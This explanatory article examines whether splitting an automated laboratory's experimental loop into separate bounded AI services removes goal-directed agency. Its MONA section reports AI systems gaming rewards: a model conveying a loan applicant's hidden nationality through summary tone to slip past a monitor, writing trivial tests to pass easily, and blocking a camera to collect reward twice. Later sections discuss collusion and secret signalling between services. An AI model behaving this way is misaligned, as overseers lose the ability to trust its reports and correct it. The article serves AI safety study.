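# Splitting a closed experimental loop into separate design, execution and analysis services

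## The experimental loop and the proposal to split it

A closed experimental loop is a cycle in which the results of earlier experiments determine which experiment comes next. A scientist who changes a recipe, measures the result and changes the recipe again is running one by hand. Since the early 2000s, software and robots have increasingly taken over this work. A single AI system can now propose experiments, send them to robots, interpret the measurements and choose what to try next. One proposal in AI safety would split such a system into separate AI services, each with a limited task, to design, run and analyse the experiments. A person or a fixed rule would choose which experiments go ahead. This is meant to keep most of the speed without building a machine that pursues an experimental goal on its own.

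### Four steps and a protein recipe

Medicinal chemists divide the loop into four steps: design, make, test and analyse. *Accelerating Drug Discovery Through Agentic AI* (Fehlis, Crain and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle for a drug candidate. Chemists propose molecules, synthesise them, measure their properties, then interpret the measurements and form hypotheses for the next set. Biologists use nearly the same cycle, which they call design-build-test-learn. One pass through the cycle is a round, and a series of rounds towards one stated objective is a campaign.

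Tuning a cell-free protein mixture is a simple example of the cycle. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes cell-free protein synthesis as a way to make proteins without growing living cells. The experimenter breaks cells open, keeps the machinery inside them (the lysate), and adds DNA that codes for the wanted protein, along with salts, energy sources and other ingredients. The ingredients interact, so the best mixture is hard to guess.

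Borkowski, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Large scale active-learning-guided exploration for in vitro protein production optimization*, varied 11 ingredients across four concentrations each, which gives 4<sup>11</sup>, or 4,194,304, possible recipes. They began with 102 recipes, 80 of them random. A robot dispensed the mixtures into the wells of a plate. The DNA coded for a protein that glows green, so they measured yield as the brightness of each well divided by that of a standard recipe. They then used the results to design another 102 recipes. The first round designed this way included a recipe ten times as productive as the standard one, and by the seventh the gains had levelled off at 34 times. They stopped after ten rounds and 1,017 recipes, about one in every 4,100 of those possible.

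### How software chooses an experiment

There are four million possible recipes and each round can test only a hundred or so, so the results depend almost entirely on which recipes are chosen. Software usually chooses them in two stages. It first fits a surrogate model to the past results. For a recipe nobody has tried, this model predicts the yield and estimates how far off that prediction may be. Borkowski and colleagues trained an ensemble of 25 models, in which a wide spread among the 25 predictions for a recipe means the predicted yield is uncertain.

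An acquisition function then turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score. A common one, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted yield. Suppose the surrogate predicts a yield of 20 for recipe A, give or take 1, and 17 for recipe B, give or take 5. With a multiple of one, A scores 21 and B scores 22, so the software runs B. B's predicted yield is lower, but it could turn out much better, and the result will improve the model more. With a multiple of zero, the software runs A. Researchers call favoring uncertain recipes exploration and favoring the highest predicted yield exploitation. A campaign that only exploits can easily get stuck near the first decent recipe it finds.

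A fuller version, written for laboratories of this kind, appears in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026):

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(y,a) + \eta\, I(\omega; Y_a \mid D_t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(a) - \kappa\,\mathrm{Risk}(a)\,\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the experiment for round $t$, chosen from the permitted set $A$. The first term is the expected value $U$ of the result $y$. The second is the information that the result $Y_a$ would give about the unknown facts $\omega$, given the data $D_t$ so far. The last two terms subtract cost and risk. The expectation depends on the loop's belief state, which is everything the loop has learned that bears on the next choice, including how uncertain it is. After each experiment, Bayes' rule updates that state by giving more weight to explanations that made the observed result likely and less to the others.

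Somebody has to decide what belongs in $A$, define the campaign's goal by writing down $U$, and set the weights $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$, because the data do not supply these parts of the formula. If $\kappa$ is zero, the optimizer ignores danger, however well it predicts.

People also change the limits of the search space partway through a campaign. *Active-learning-guided optimization of cell-free systems for genome-wide transcriptomic profiling* describes a campaign to increase the yield of messenger RNA instead of protein. By the end of plate 6, the yield had stalled at about four times the starting level, and the researchers noticed that the best 50 recipes tended strongly towards the highest permitted concentration of NTPs, the building blocks of RNA. They raised the limits for NTPs and a magnesium salt, and the yield rose markedly on the next plate. When further increases brought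 little improvement, they ended the campaign. The acquisition function could not have raised the limits itself, because it scores only recipes within the search space that people set.

### From self-driving laboratory to unified optimizer

In a self-driving laboratory, software selects the experiments and automated equipment carries them out. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot system for early drug discovery that followed Adam, a machine that tested hypotheses about yeast genes. King excludes robots that work through a chemist's list, because selection and interpretation must be part of the loop. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe self-driving laboratories as common across materials science and chemistry, less than a decade after the first one for materials research.

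Merging the steps completely would produce a unified optimizer, a single system that proposes, selects and interprets experiments without outside approval between rounds. Smith, Wong and colleagues came close to one on the protein task in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected GPT-5, OpenAI's large language model, to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 wrote the recipes for each plate, received the yields, interpreted them in notebook entries and wrote the next batch. A validation program rejected plates that the robots could not run. The system tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months (OpenAI gives the figures as 36,000 and 580). The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier result.

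Some of that gain came from the people's work. Between rounds they bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, changed the DNA and the preparation of the lysate, and from the fourth round gave the model a web browser and data-analysis tools. A loop can therefore be more or less unified, and observers can disagree about where a given laboratory falls. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) cites the A-Lab at Berkeley, which synthesises new materials, as a demonstration of full autonomy, with a loop that runs entirely independent of human supervision. But Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, found people there setting the direction of inquiry and deciding what to test next, and graduate students logging in from bed to deal with a jammed rack.

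### The same round, run both ways

The proposal to split the loop applies engineer Eric Drexler's idea of comprehensive AI services to the laboratory. Instead of one general agent, there are many services that each do one bounded task and then stop. The design service proposes experiments. In the selection step, a person or a fixed rule chooses one proposed experiment or batch to run. For the protein campaign, a fixed rule might be as simple as "run the 102 recipes with the highest scores". The execution service then carries out the chosen experiments, which covers both "make" and "test", and the analysis service turns the raw measurements into results.

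| In one round of the protein campaign | Unified optimizer | Split loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The optimizer, which carries its reading of past rounds forward | A laboratory database, from which each service gets what its task needs |
| Who proposes recipes | The optimizer | The design service, which returns a list of candidates and stops |
| Who picks | The optimizer | A person, or a rule that people wrote before the campaign |
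| Who makes and measures | Robots, on the optimizer's instruction | The execution service, for the picked recipes only |
| Who interprets | The optimizer | The analysis service, which records the yields and stops |
| Who can stop the campaign | An operator who interrupts it | The person who picks, by picking nothing; under a fixed rule, an operator or a stopping condition in the rule |

The last row matters because it concerns what happens when nobody intervenes. A unified optimizer keeps running until somebody stops it, whereas a split loop with a person at the selection step halts by default, since nothing reaches the robots until that person acts. If a fixed rule replaces that person, recipes can flow to the robots all night, and someone must again intervene to stop them early.

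*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction. It grades autonomy by the outermost feedback loop that a system can reliably close without a mandatory human gate, meaning a human intervention that the ordinary workflow cannot continue without. A person who picks the recipes is such a gate. Because a fixed rule is not a human intervention, a split loop that uses one can be just as closed by this measure as a unified optimizer. The measure does not settle whether the split loop is also as much of an agent, which is a harder question.

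Laboratories already divide their software into parts, but rarely in the way the proposal would. Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, built their protein campaign from five modules. The Sampler draws the first recipes, the Designer lays them out on plates, the Instructor writes commands for the liquid handler, the Experimenter covers the physical work, and the Learner analyses the yields and selects the next recipes. In four rounds they raised the yields of two antibacterial proteins two- to ninefold. The modules do not split the loop as proposed, because the Learner handles both analysis and selection. It selects recipes by a set procedure that favours those that are both uncertain and unlike one another. An engineer could move that procedure into a separate module and call it a fixed rule, but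 the laboratory would still run exactly the same experiments.

Tippy, the drug-discovery system that Fehlis and colleagues built, has specialised agents for molecules, laboratory work, analysis and reports, plus a safety agent that screens requests. An AI Supervisor above the specialists tracks the project's objectives, assigns tasks and suggests what to do next, so the objectives are still held in one place even though the labour is divided.

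In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the step from analysis back to design, which the proposal would guard. They write that this step needs a human in every round today. In their system, a researcher first approves the campaign's objective, method, budget and permitted samples. Within those limits the agent chooses measurements without further sign-off, though it cannot command the instrument directly and the researcher can stop it at any time. In a trial on a dye reaction, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results over 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher. A person making the selections would have had to stay awake for roughly that amount of work. This compromise would not be allowed under the strict proposal, because a model still chooses the measurements even though execution is separate.

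### A hundred days

Whether to split the loop matters because time is limited, most of all when a new pathogen appears. The 100 Days Mission, launched in 2021, aims to have safe and affordable diagnostics, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat being identified, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). In practice that means approved rapid tests, a first treatment with emergency authorisation, and an authorised vaccine that factories can start producing at scale. The Secretariat acknowledges in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) that the target is not yet achievable in many areas.

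An Ebola epidemic has since tested it. On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, for which no approved vaccine existed. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, report that the first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time the same step took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. At day 100 there was still no approved vaccine. The first candidate designed for this virus entered an efficacy trial on 30 November (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026), 199 days after the declaration. By then the country had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths (Xinhua, *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo*, 2026).

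Laboratory loops account for only part of those days. Lurie and Kelland insist that faster vaccine design achieves little if factories, trial sites, regulators and funders are not ready too. But researchers do use cell-free mixtures to prototype antibodies quickly, and the case for a tight loop is that delays in such work add up round by round. If a campaign takes ten rounds, as the 2020 protein campaign did, and each round waits one day for a person to pick the next batch, the waiting uses up ten days, a tenth of the time allowed.

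The same emergency also provides the case against a unified optimizer, because one working on countermeasures would be an autonomous system choosing and running biological experiments, which the proposal is meant to avoid. King, who is enthusiastic about automated science, warns that it could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat expects AI to speed up countermeasures but also warns that generative design tools could make it easier to create new or modified pathogens. OpenAI acknowledges that even the protein work, which is harmless in itself, may have implications for biosecurity. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* also rejects full autonomy for national facilities shared by many research groups, calling it an unacceptable operational risk because failures there are expensive and every group's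 experiments are different.

Whether the split is worthwhile depends on whether it removes agency or only relocates it, and on how much time it adds. In a unified optimizer, the goal-directed behaviour is easy to locate because one system keeps the belief state and acts on it. If that system no longer selects the experiments, the objective, the accumulated data and the cycle itself still remain. The person who makes the selection may then steer the campaign, or the whole arrangement may continue to pursue its objective although none of its parts does so alone, which is called emergent agency. The added time depends on how often a campaign needs a decision from outside and how long the robots stand idle waiting for it.

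## What makes a service bounded, and why that might remove agency

The proposal depends heavily on what "bounded" means. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies the word to services that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In a laboratory, two more limits matter: what a service can remember between calls and what it can start without anyone's consent.

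A task is bounded if someone can state in advance what goes in, what must come out and when the work is finished. "Return 102 recipes that fit on this plate" is bounded, while "Improve the yield" is unbounded because no output completes it. Memory is bounded if the only information carried from one call to the next is what the caller passes in. The time horizon is how far ahead consequences count when the service chooses its output, which differs from how long it runs. For example, a chess program can take half a second to pick a move for its effect forty moves later. Resources are the computing time, money, reagents and robot hours that one call can use. Authority is everything the service can cause without another party's approval.

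Dividing software into modules does not by itself impose any of the five limits. Drexler borrows from that practice, but a module is only a way of organising code. It can keep a permanent record, run for months and control every robot in the building. Cutting a unified optimizer into ten modules that share one database and one score changes none of those limits. An engineer could also bound a single undivided program quite tightly by wiping its memory after each call and removing its access to the robots.

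| Limit | Pipetting robot | One call to an acquisition function | Language model that keeps notes between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Dispense the listed volumes | Score the listed recipes | Whatever the request and the notes together ask for |
| Memory | None needed between plates | None; the caller supplies the surrogate model | Its own notes, which grow |
| Time horizon | The current plate | The next experiment, plus any bonus for information | Possibly the whole campaign |
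| Resources | One plate and its reagents | A moment of computing | Small for each call, with no natural cap over many |
| Authority | Moves real liquids, as instructed | None | Depends on its tools |

The robot has the most physical power of the three services but is still bounded. The acquisition function accounts for experiments after the next one only through its information bonus, whose size people set. The language model is the hard case because each call may be short and use little compute, but its notes connect the calls. In round two it can write "save the high-magnesium recipes for round six", and in round six it can read that line and follow it. The concern is that the service can write instructions to itself in this way. A file of past yields would be less of a concern, since any database could supply the same numbers.

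### Drexler's argument

Drexler was arguing against the habit, common in AI safety at the time, of picturing advanced AI as one mind-like agent with a goal for the future of the world. His favourite counterexample is translation. A translation system may draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is finished once it has translated the text it was given. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler answers that this applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. For a system that must translate one sentence quickly and cheaply, acquiring resources is wasted effort, which developers can train the system to avoid.

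He also denies that many such services together form one large agent. Services can compete or criticise each other's proposals, and there is no standard way to merge their preferences into a single utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes that an ideally rational agent maximises.

He has since restated the case for large language models, and now describes open agencies, in which people assign roles to many AI systems, as the alternative to a unitary agent. The structure of the argument is unchanged, but he had wrongly expected specialised services to come from specialised systems. A single general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. He regards such models as lacking goals of their own, but finds them far from reassuring, because a prompt can get them to play an agent with goals, including terrible ones.

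Applied to the experimental loop, the argument runs:

1. Each service finishes a delimited task and then stops.
2. Agency requires goals that something pursues across tasks.
3. In the split loop, people or fixed rules link one task to the next.
4. So neither the services nor the loop they form is an agent.

The first premise is weak because limiting a service's output does not limit the planning behind it. The task "return 102 recipes" ends when the recipes arrive, but the service may have looked ten rounds ahead to choose them. Drexler replies that optimising a system for one task removes abilities the task does not need, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. That reply was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, because a laboratory that uses a general language model for design also gets all of the model's other abilities. Control over inputs is the better reply today.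 Drexler points out that a component cannot pass on information it does not have. A design service that never learns when the campaign ends has less information to plan with, although it can estimate roughly which round it is in from the number of past results.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) hold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of what it has chosen to value, which supports Drexler's second premise. But they also observe that surrounding software can put a goal into the text of every call, and that even a language model with no goal training will then produce goal-directed behaviour. A laboratory does this when it opens each design request with "maximise the yield", so the service loses the goal after each call and gets it back at the start of the next. A defender of the premise can reply that the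 goal is now in a file that people can read and edit, and that a service which stops after one task gains nothing by protecting it. That is a real safety benefit, but it is a weaker claim than the premise, because the goal still exists and something still pursues it across tasks.

Under the third premise, people or rules link the services, but a person who picks from a list can only choose options that the design service wrote. As Bengio and colleagues note, even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because its users act on the answers. Drexler responds that developers can score advice on how well it would turn out if followed, without counting whether anyone follows it. The score then doesn't reward the service for making a proposal persuasive. He also expects people to keep strategic decisions, where speed matters less, and to feel more pressure to hand over tactical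 ones. Approving a campaign is clearly strategic, but picking the seventh of ten batches looks much more tactical, so the premise might hold at the start of a campaign and fail later if people hand over those choices.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because agency could still emerge from the services in combination. Drexler concedes that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, and that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour. His best reason for denying that a pool of services is one agent is that the services compete and check each other. That reason fits an experimental loop badly, because design, execution and analysis take turns working toward one objective rather than competing.

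By his own account, collusion is easier when there are few actors, they are similar, and they make repeated decisions that all of them can observe. Three services built on the same language model, passing results around for ten rounds, come close to meeting all of these conditions. A laboratory could use the remedies he suggests, which are several design services from different developers, others that only criticise proposals, and fixed copies that keep no memory. So the argument makes it plausible that no single service has to be an agent. Whether the whole loop is an agent depends on the definition of agency, for which formal tests exist.

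### Scientist AI and the choice of experiments

Bengio and colleagues arrive at a similar design from a different starting point. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain the world instead of acting in it. Its world model generates theories and weights them by Bayes' rule, using a prior that favors simple ones. Its inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

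The 2025 paper proposing Scientist AI argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system) together. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but drop the goal-directedness, and its only actions would be to compute answers. It would also carry no memory between questions, so the same question asked twice would get the same result. The paper is a research plan, with no working system to test.

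It does deal directly with experiments. After each round of data, Scientist AI would hold a set of weighted theories, and a separate generator would propose experiments likely to tell those theories apart. The measure is information gain, the same quantity as the second term in the formula for choosing experiments given earlier. For one simulated outcome $y$ of experiment $a$, supposing theory $\theta$ is true, the gain is

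$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta, a)}{p(y \mid a)}$$

and the value of the experiment is the average over theories and outcomes. Suppose two theories about magnesium are equally likely. One gives a 90% chance that extra magnesium raises the yield, the other 10%. Before the test, the overall chance of a rise is 50%. If the first theory is true, a rise gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a fall loses 2.32 bits, which averages out at 0.53 bits. The second theory gives the same average. An experiment for which both theories predict 50% gains nothing.

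Calculating this gain for every possible experiment would take too long. Bengio and colleagues would train one neural network to estimate it from simulated examples, then train the generator to propose experiments with higher estimated gain more often. Humans would run the experiments it samples. A second copy of Scientist AI would act as a guardrail and block dangerous or unethical ones.

This step involves less human selection than it may appear. The paper describes people carrying out the sampled experiments but not choosing among alternatives, so in effect the generator selects the experiments and the guardrail can reject them. A laboratory would have to add a human choice, for instance by asking for twenty samples and letting a chemist pick one.

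Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. Their own research cycle also adds new observations to the data and repeats, but three things keep it from being the agent they warn about. The new data change the weights on theories, and no plan carries over from one round to the next. The generator selects for information rather than a particular result. Finally, a proposal becomes an experiment only through people.

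A self-driving laboratory takes people out of the loop. If its campaign is to raise protein yield or find a working antibody, the system is no longer neutral either, because Bengio and colleagues define a system that prefers one outcome to another as goal-directed. The absence of a stored plan is then the only remaining reason to think the system lacks agency. Scientist AI is therefore a better model for campaigns to find out how something works than for campaigns to make something work, and urgent medical work needs many of the second kind. For those, Bengio and colleagues' fallback is a weak agent rather than no agent. They allow that a narrow agent might be safe enough if its abilities and permitted actions stay within one domain, and one of their examples is a system that operates a drug-discovery robot.

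### Training on outcomes

The limits described so far concern how a laboratory uses a service, and training can defeat them. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model try things and adjusts it so that outputs that earned more reward become more likely. Suppose a developer trains a design service on thousands of simulated campaigns and rewards it for the improvement between the first round and the last. Even if the laboratory calls the service only once a round and wipes its memory in between, the service could still have learned to propose poor recipes in round one, because a low start makes for a large improvement. It needs no memory of earlier rounds to do this, because training has built the plan into the model's weights, and every call uses the same weights.

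Rewarding the final yield instead would remove that trick but not the planning. The service would learn to make choices in round two that benefit round ten, which is the pursuit of a goal across tasks that the split was meant to remove.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study the harmful version, which they call multi-step reward hacking: an undesired strategy that earns a high reward and needs at least two steps to work. Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what each step earns. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later, up to the last step $T$:

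$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing the outcome. The service can still learn to take far-sighted actions, but only those whose later usefulness the overseer can recognize.

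In a protein campaign, $r^I$ might be the best yield in the current batch. Training on $r^I$ alone would produce a service that only exploits, so the approval term has to reward exploration, much as the uncertainty bonus does in an acquisition function. People specify both terms in advance to account for future value.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small test environments. In the one closest to a split loop, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor reads everything and penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

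With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The first step had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant, who should be accepted according to the data, the summary cited a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English applicant with identical finances, who should be rejected according to the data, it cited very little disposable income. Swapping only the nationalities sharply reduced the model's performance. Under MONA, the swap made no difference, and the model scored about as well as is possible using cash flow alone.

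This should worry anyone who plans to split a loop. The two calls shared no memory and passed only a monitored text between them, but they still coordinated because one final reward trained both steps. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, however. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid them. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject.

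In the second environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made passing easy. MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice, while fully short-sighted agents did not.

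The approval must be a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing it on outcomes. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and scored the decision, and the hidden signalling returned. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it waited for the final yield and then used it to grade each earlier batch.

It is less clear whether services that developers train separately would also learn to coordinate. In an auction experiment, two competing agents tried out secret signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 to show a high limit and 0.01 to show a low one, but never settled on using them. The researchers report the experiment as inconclusive and blame the training set-up, so it is weak evidence that such services would not coordinate.

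MONA lowers performance. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer who shared that view would never have approved it. Similarly, a design service trained with MONA would not learn to propose a batch that looks pointless to every chemist but improves results four rounds later.

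How much performance a campaign loses depends on the overseer. In theory, MONA loses none if the approval term reflects perfect foresight. If it reflects an expert's foresight, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the grid, when approval was noisy, agents had to plan several steps ahead to do the task well, but they cheated again when they planned too far ahead. A developer could likewise reward a design service over two or three rounds instead of one or ten. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the loss was too great for the models of the day and recommended better monitoring first. They meant MONA for much more capable systems.

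MONA also does not stop cheating within a single step. If a campaign measures protein by green brightness, a batch containing an ingredient that glows green would score well without any planning. MONA removes only the incentive to plan across steps, so a model that learned to do this in earlier training may keep doing so. Laboratories that use somebody else's model, as Ginkgo did with GPT-5, can limit its task, memory, resources and authority, but the developer's training has already shaped how far ahead it plans.

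## When a set of services counts as an agent

A closed loop can do things that none of its parts can. In a protein campaign, neither the pipetting robot nor the analysis service could find a better recipe alone, but the whole loop regularly does. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call such behaviour emergent and distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A termite colony's ability to build a mound that no single termite could build is an emergent capability. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they attribute a goal to a system only when doing so helps predict what the system will do. The goal of building a mound helps a lot in predicting what the colony will do, but very little in predicting what a single termite will do.

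Laboratories build loops to get the emergent capability, so having it is not an objection to the split, although it still carries risk. Hammond and colleagues warn that narrow tools for planning research, predicting molecular properties and synthesising chemicals could combine into a test-and-iterate workflow far more capable than any of them. The proposal is about goals rather than capability, and there is little evidence about collective goals. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, only simpler examples such as a swarm of termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination. Most of the argument therefore rests on definitions and small formal models.

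### Loops and conditions

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, has the definition that is quickest to apply. It counts a system built on a language model as an agent if the system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A design service that returns 102 recipes and stops has no such cycle, but the campaign around it does. Every closed experimental loop has this cycle by definition, so the criterion can't be used to distinguish a successful split from a failed one.

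Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, ask for more. On their account a system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

1. It can generate actions towards some objective, using information from its environment.
2. It can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
3. When that relationship changes, it can adapt its behaviour in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

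A system with functional agency chooses how to pursue an objective but need not choose the objective itself. A laboratory therefore can't show that its loop isn't an agent by pointing out that people wrote the objective. Miehling and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat acts on the temperature but has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt, so they exclude it. They place language models low on the scale because these models rely on correlations to predict outcomes and adapt only to what is in the current context.

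In a split loop, different services can meet different conditions for agency. The design service generates actions, the surrogate model represents outcomes, and refitting that model after each round provides the adaptation. The definition doesn't require one program to do all three, and Miehling and colleagues argue that interaction between simpler agents can produce system-level agency. They describe ways this could happen but give no procedure for deciding whether it has.

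### Changing the world and watching the choices

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a procedure for identifying agents. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule connecting what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

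The main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It ends up on the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, it goes left instead. The experimenter can also test what the mouse's goal is by making its position no longer affect whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

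The thermostat fails this test too. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the wiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that a finished reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. A laboratory that tests only the finished design service could miss goal-directedness that came from training, as with the language model that learned to hide nationality in a loan summary.

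The closest case to a campaign in Kenton and colleagues' paper is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a payoff. They draw two rounds, in which the choice and payoff from the first influence the policy in the second. They then remove the first choice and payoff from the diagram, keep their influence as a direct link, and merge the two rounds. The remaining policy responds to how the payoffs arise, so it counts as an agent's under their test.

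In a protein campaign, the options are recipes and the payoffs are yields. The analysis service can write the first round's yields to a database and shut down, and a fresh copy of the design service can read them the next morning. The first round still influences the second, although neither service remembers anything. Limits on memory stop a service from leaving itself instructions, but they do not remove this influence, and a laboratory that did remove it would no longer have a closed loop.

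The result of the test depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. In Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example, the blueprint is the decision if the model includes it, but the thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out. An auditor who left out the design service could likewise conclude that the recipe the robot dispenses is the decision.

Ryan Carey raised a related objection in a comment on the paper's forum announcement, *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022). The test works well once somebody has divided a system into policies and the things they affect, but physical systems do not come already divided this way. Laboratory software is easier to divide than an animal's nervous system because engineers have already drawn boundaries between its parts, but it is disputed whether those boundaries are the right ones.

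### Two services and one reward

Actor-critic algorithms, a common design in reinforcement learning, show why it matters where we draw the boundary around an agent. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. If $Y$ is the predicted reward for the action taken and $R$ is the reward that follows, the actor maximises $Y$ and the critic maximises $-(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when the prediction is exactly right. The pair clearly pursues reward, even though neither component has the objective of raising $R$.

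Kenton and colleagues found two agents here. The critic responds when actions begin to have different effects, but the actor does not respond unless the critic's predictions change. They also showed that an analyst who carelessly diagrams only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. They suggested redrawing the pair as a single agent that pursues reward, but gave no rule for when this is legitimate.

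Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply one. A group is a collective agent when a simpler model, with one agent in place of the group, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Model every part in detail. Each has an output and a mechanism, the rule that produces the output, and one mechanism may respond to another.
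2. Propose a simpler model that replaces several parts with one.
3. Write a translation from the detailed model to the simple one, both for the values of the variables and for interventions on the mechanisms.
4. For every intervention that has a translation, check that the two models predict the same results.
5. Check that the merged part behaves rationally, which in the main version means that in every situation it picks whatever gives the highest expected value of some utility function.

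In symbols, step 4 requires

$$P_{\mathcal{M};\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{\mathcal{M}^*;\,\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

The left side is the detailed model $\mathcal{M}$ under an intervention $y$, with $\tau$ translating its variables $V$. The right side is the simple model $\mathcal{M}^*$ under the translated intervention $\omega(y)$. Jørgensen and colleagues also call an agent non-trivial only if its response to the same inputs differs between at least two situations, because anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value.

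To apply this to the loop, let the critic be an analysis service that also fits the surrogate model, with accurate prediction as its only task. Let the actor be a design service that proposes the recipe with the highest predicted yield, and suppose for now that the selection step always approves it. There are two recipes, a standard one and one with extra magnesium. Each reaction either runs well or stalls. If recipe $a$ runs well with probability $s_a$, and the plate reader records a high yield with probability $r_1$ when a reaction runs well and $r_0$ when it stalls, the accurate prediction for recipe $a$ is

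$$q_a = r_0(1-s_a) + r_1 s_a$$

Suppose the standard recipe works well 30% of the time and the magnesium recipe 60%, with $r_1 = 0.9$ and $r_0 = 0.1$. An experimenter can change the environment and see which recipe the pair of services runs.

| Change to the world | Prediction, standard recipe | Prediction, extra magnesium | Recipe the pair runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.58 | Extra magnesium |
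| A new lysate swaps the two recipes' chances of running well | 0.58 | 0.34 | Standard |
| A contaminant makes stalled reactions glow and hides the glow of good ones | 0.66 | 0.42 | Standard |

A single agent that wanted high recorded yields would make the same choice in every row, because $q_a$ is also the expected reward of running recipe $a$. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of these probabilities. So one service that only predicts well and another that only maximises the prediction together maximise the real reward, although neither has that goal. In the last row, that reward is what the plate reader records, and the pair switches to the recipe that stalls more often. A chemist would fear the same behaviour from a unified optimizer.

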